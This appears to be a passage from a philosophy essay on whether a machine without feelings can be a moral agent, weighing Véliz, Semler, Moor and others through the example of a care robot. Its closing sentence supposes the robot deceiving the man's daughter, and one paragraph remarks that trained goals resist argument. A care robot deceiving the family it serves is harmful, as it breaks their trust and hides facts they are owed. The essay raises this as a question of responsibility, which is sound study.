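### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Carissa Véliz thinks that a machine without feelings can't be a moral agent. She imagines moral zombies, creatures that behave just like people but have no experiences. If a woman tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, it moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, because only a being that can feel pleasure and pain could identify moral problems and respond to them adequately.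 Without feelings, the robot could only list the man's shame as a factor, perhaps with a numerical weight.

Part of what Véliz finds missing is knowledge of what pain is like. The rest is caring about pain, which is a motive. Like Hume, she thinks beliefs alone can't supply a motive.

Semler rejects both requirements. People have a first-person concept of pain, from feeling it, and a third-person concept that they use when somebody else is hurt. A being with only the third-person concept could still know what causes pain, how it changes behaviour and that those who feel it want it to stop. People understand why harming an octopus would be wrong, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. As for motives, many philosophers define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, so Semler thinks an agent without feelings could still want others to be well off.

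Véliz responds to examples like the octopus by accepting that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain to sympathise with it, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. But she thinks that one needs some experience of pleasure and pain to start from. Semler asks why a small sample of experience should be essential when it may be nothing like the suffering in question. Semler admits that her own view is partly speculative, because nothing yet exists that has moral understanding without consciousness.

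Semler's reply is convincing for most of what the care robot has to decide. If the robot has learned from the man's face and complaints which ways of lifting him hurt and how much he minds, it is hard to name anything else about lifting him that only a carer who has had backache could know. Comparing different kinds of suffering may be harder. A person can use her own memories to judge whether an hour of shame is worse than an hour of backache, but the robot has only other people's reports.

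Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. Language models have made this at least partly out of date, because a user can often argue one out of an answer. It is harder to argue one out of a goal it acquired in training.

She also worries that companies will escape responsibility if people start to blame machines. The Andersons share this concern, although they build ethical machines. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, they deny that their machines are full ethical agents and say that the designers and builders should take the blame for any unethical behaviour, so a care company can't excuse itself by saying that its robot reasons from moral premises.

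### Judging by decisions and justifications

Moor answers doubts like these by saying that people can assess a machine's ethical competence from its decisions and its justifications for them. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, report a similar argument from philosophers who define moral agency by behaviour. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so people already rely on what they can observe when they treat one another as moral agents. Under a more cautious version, moral agency still requires inner mental states, as it traditionally has, but people should treat a machine that shows the usual signs of these states as if it had them.

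This is a good answer to Hills, whose six abilities all show in what an agent says and does. It also meets the demand for right reasons as far as those reasons affect what the agent would do in other cases. It can't satisfy Véliz, whose zombies make the same decisions and give the same justifications as people, or Sparrow, who isn't asking how competent a machine is. But if what the robot lacked never affected its decisions or justifications, the man would be just as safe and his secret just as secure, though the lack could still affect whether the robot deserves blame.

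Behdadi and Munthe suggest that philosophers stop debating the conditions for moral agency and instead ask how far to include machines in practices such as holding one another responsible. For the care company, that means that before the robot answers its first call, someone must decide who will deal with the daughter's complaint if the robot deceives her.
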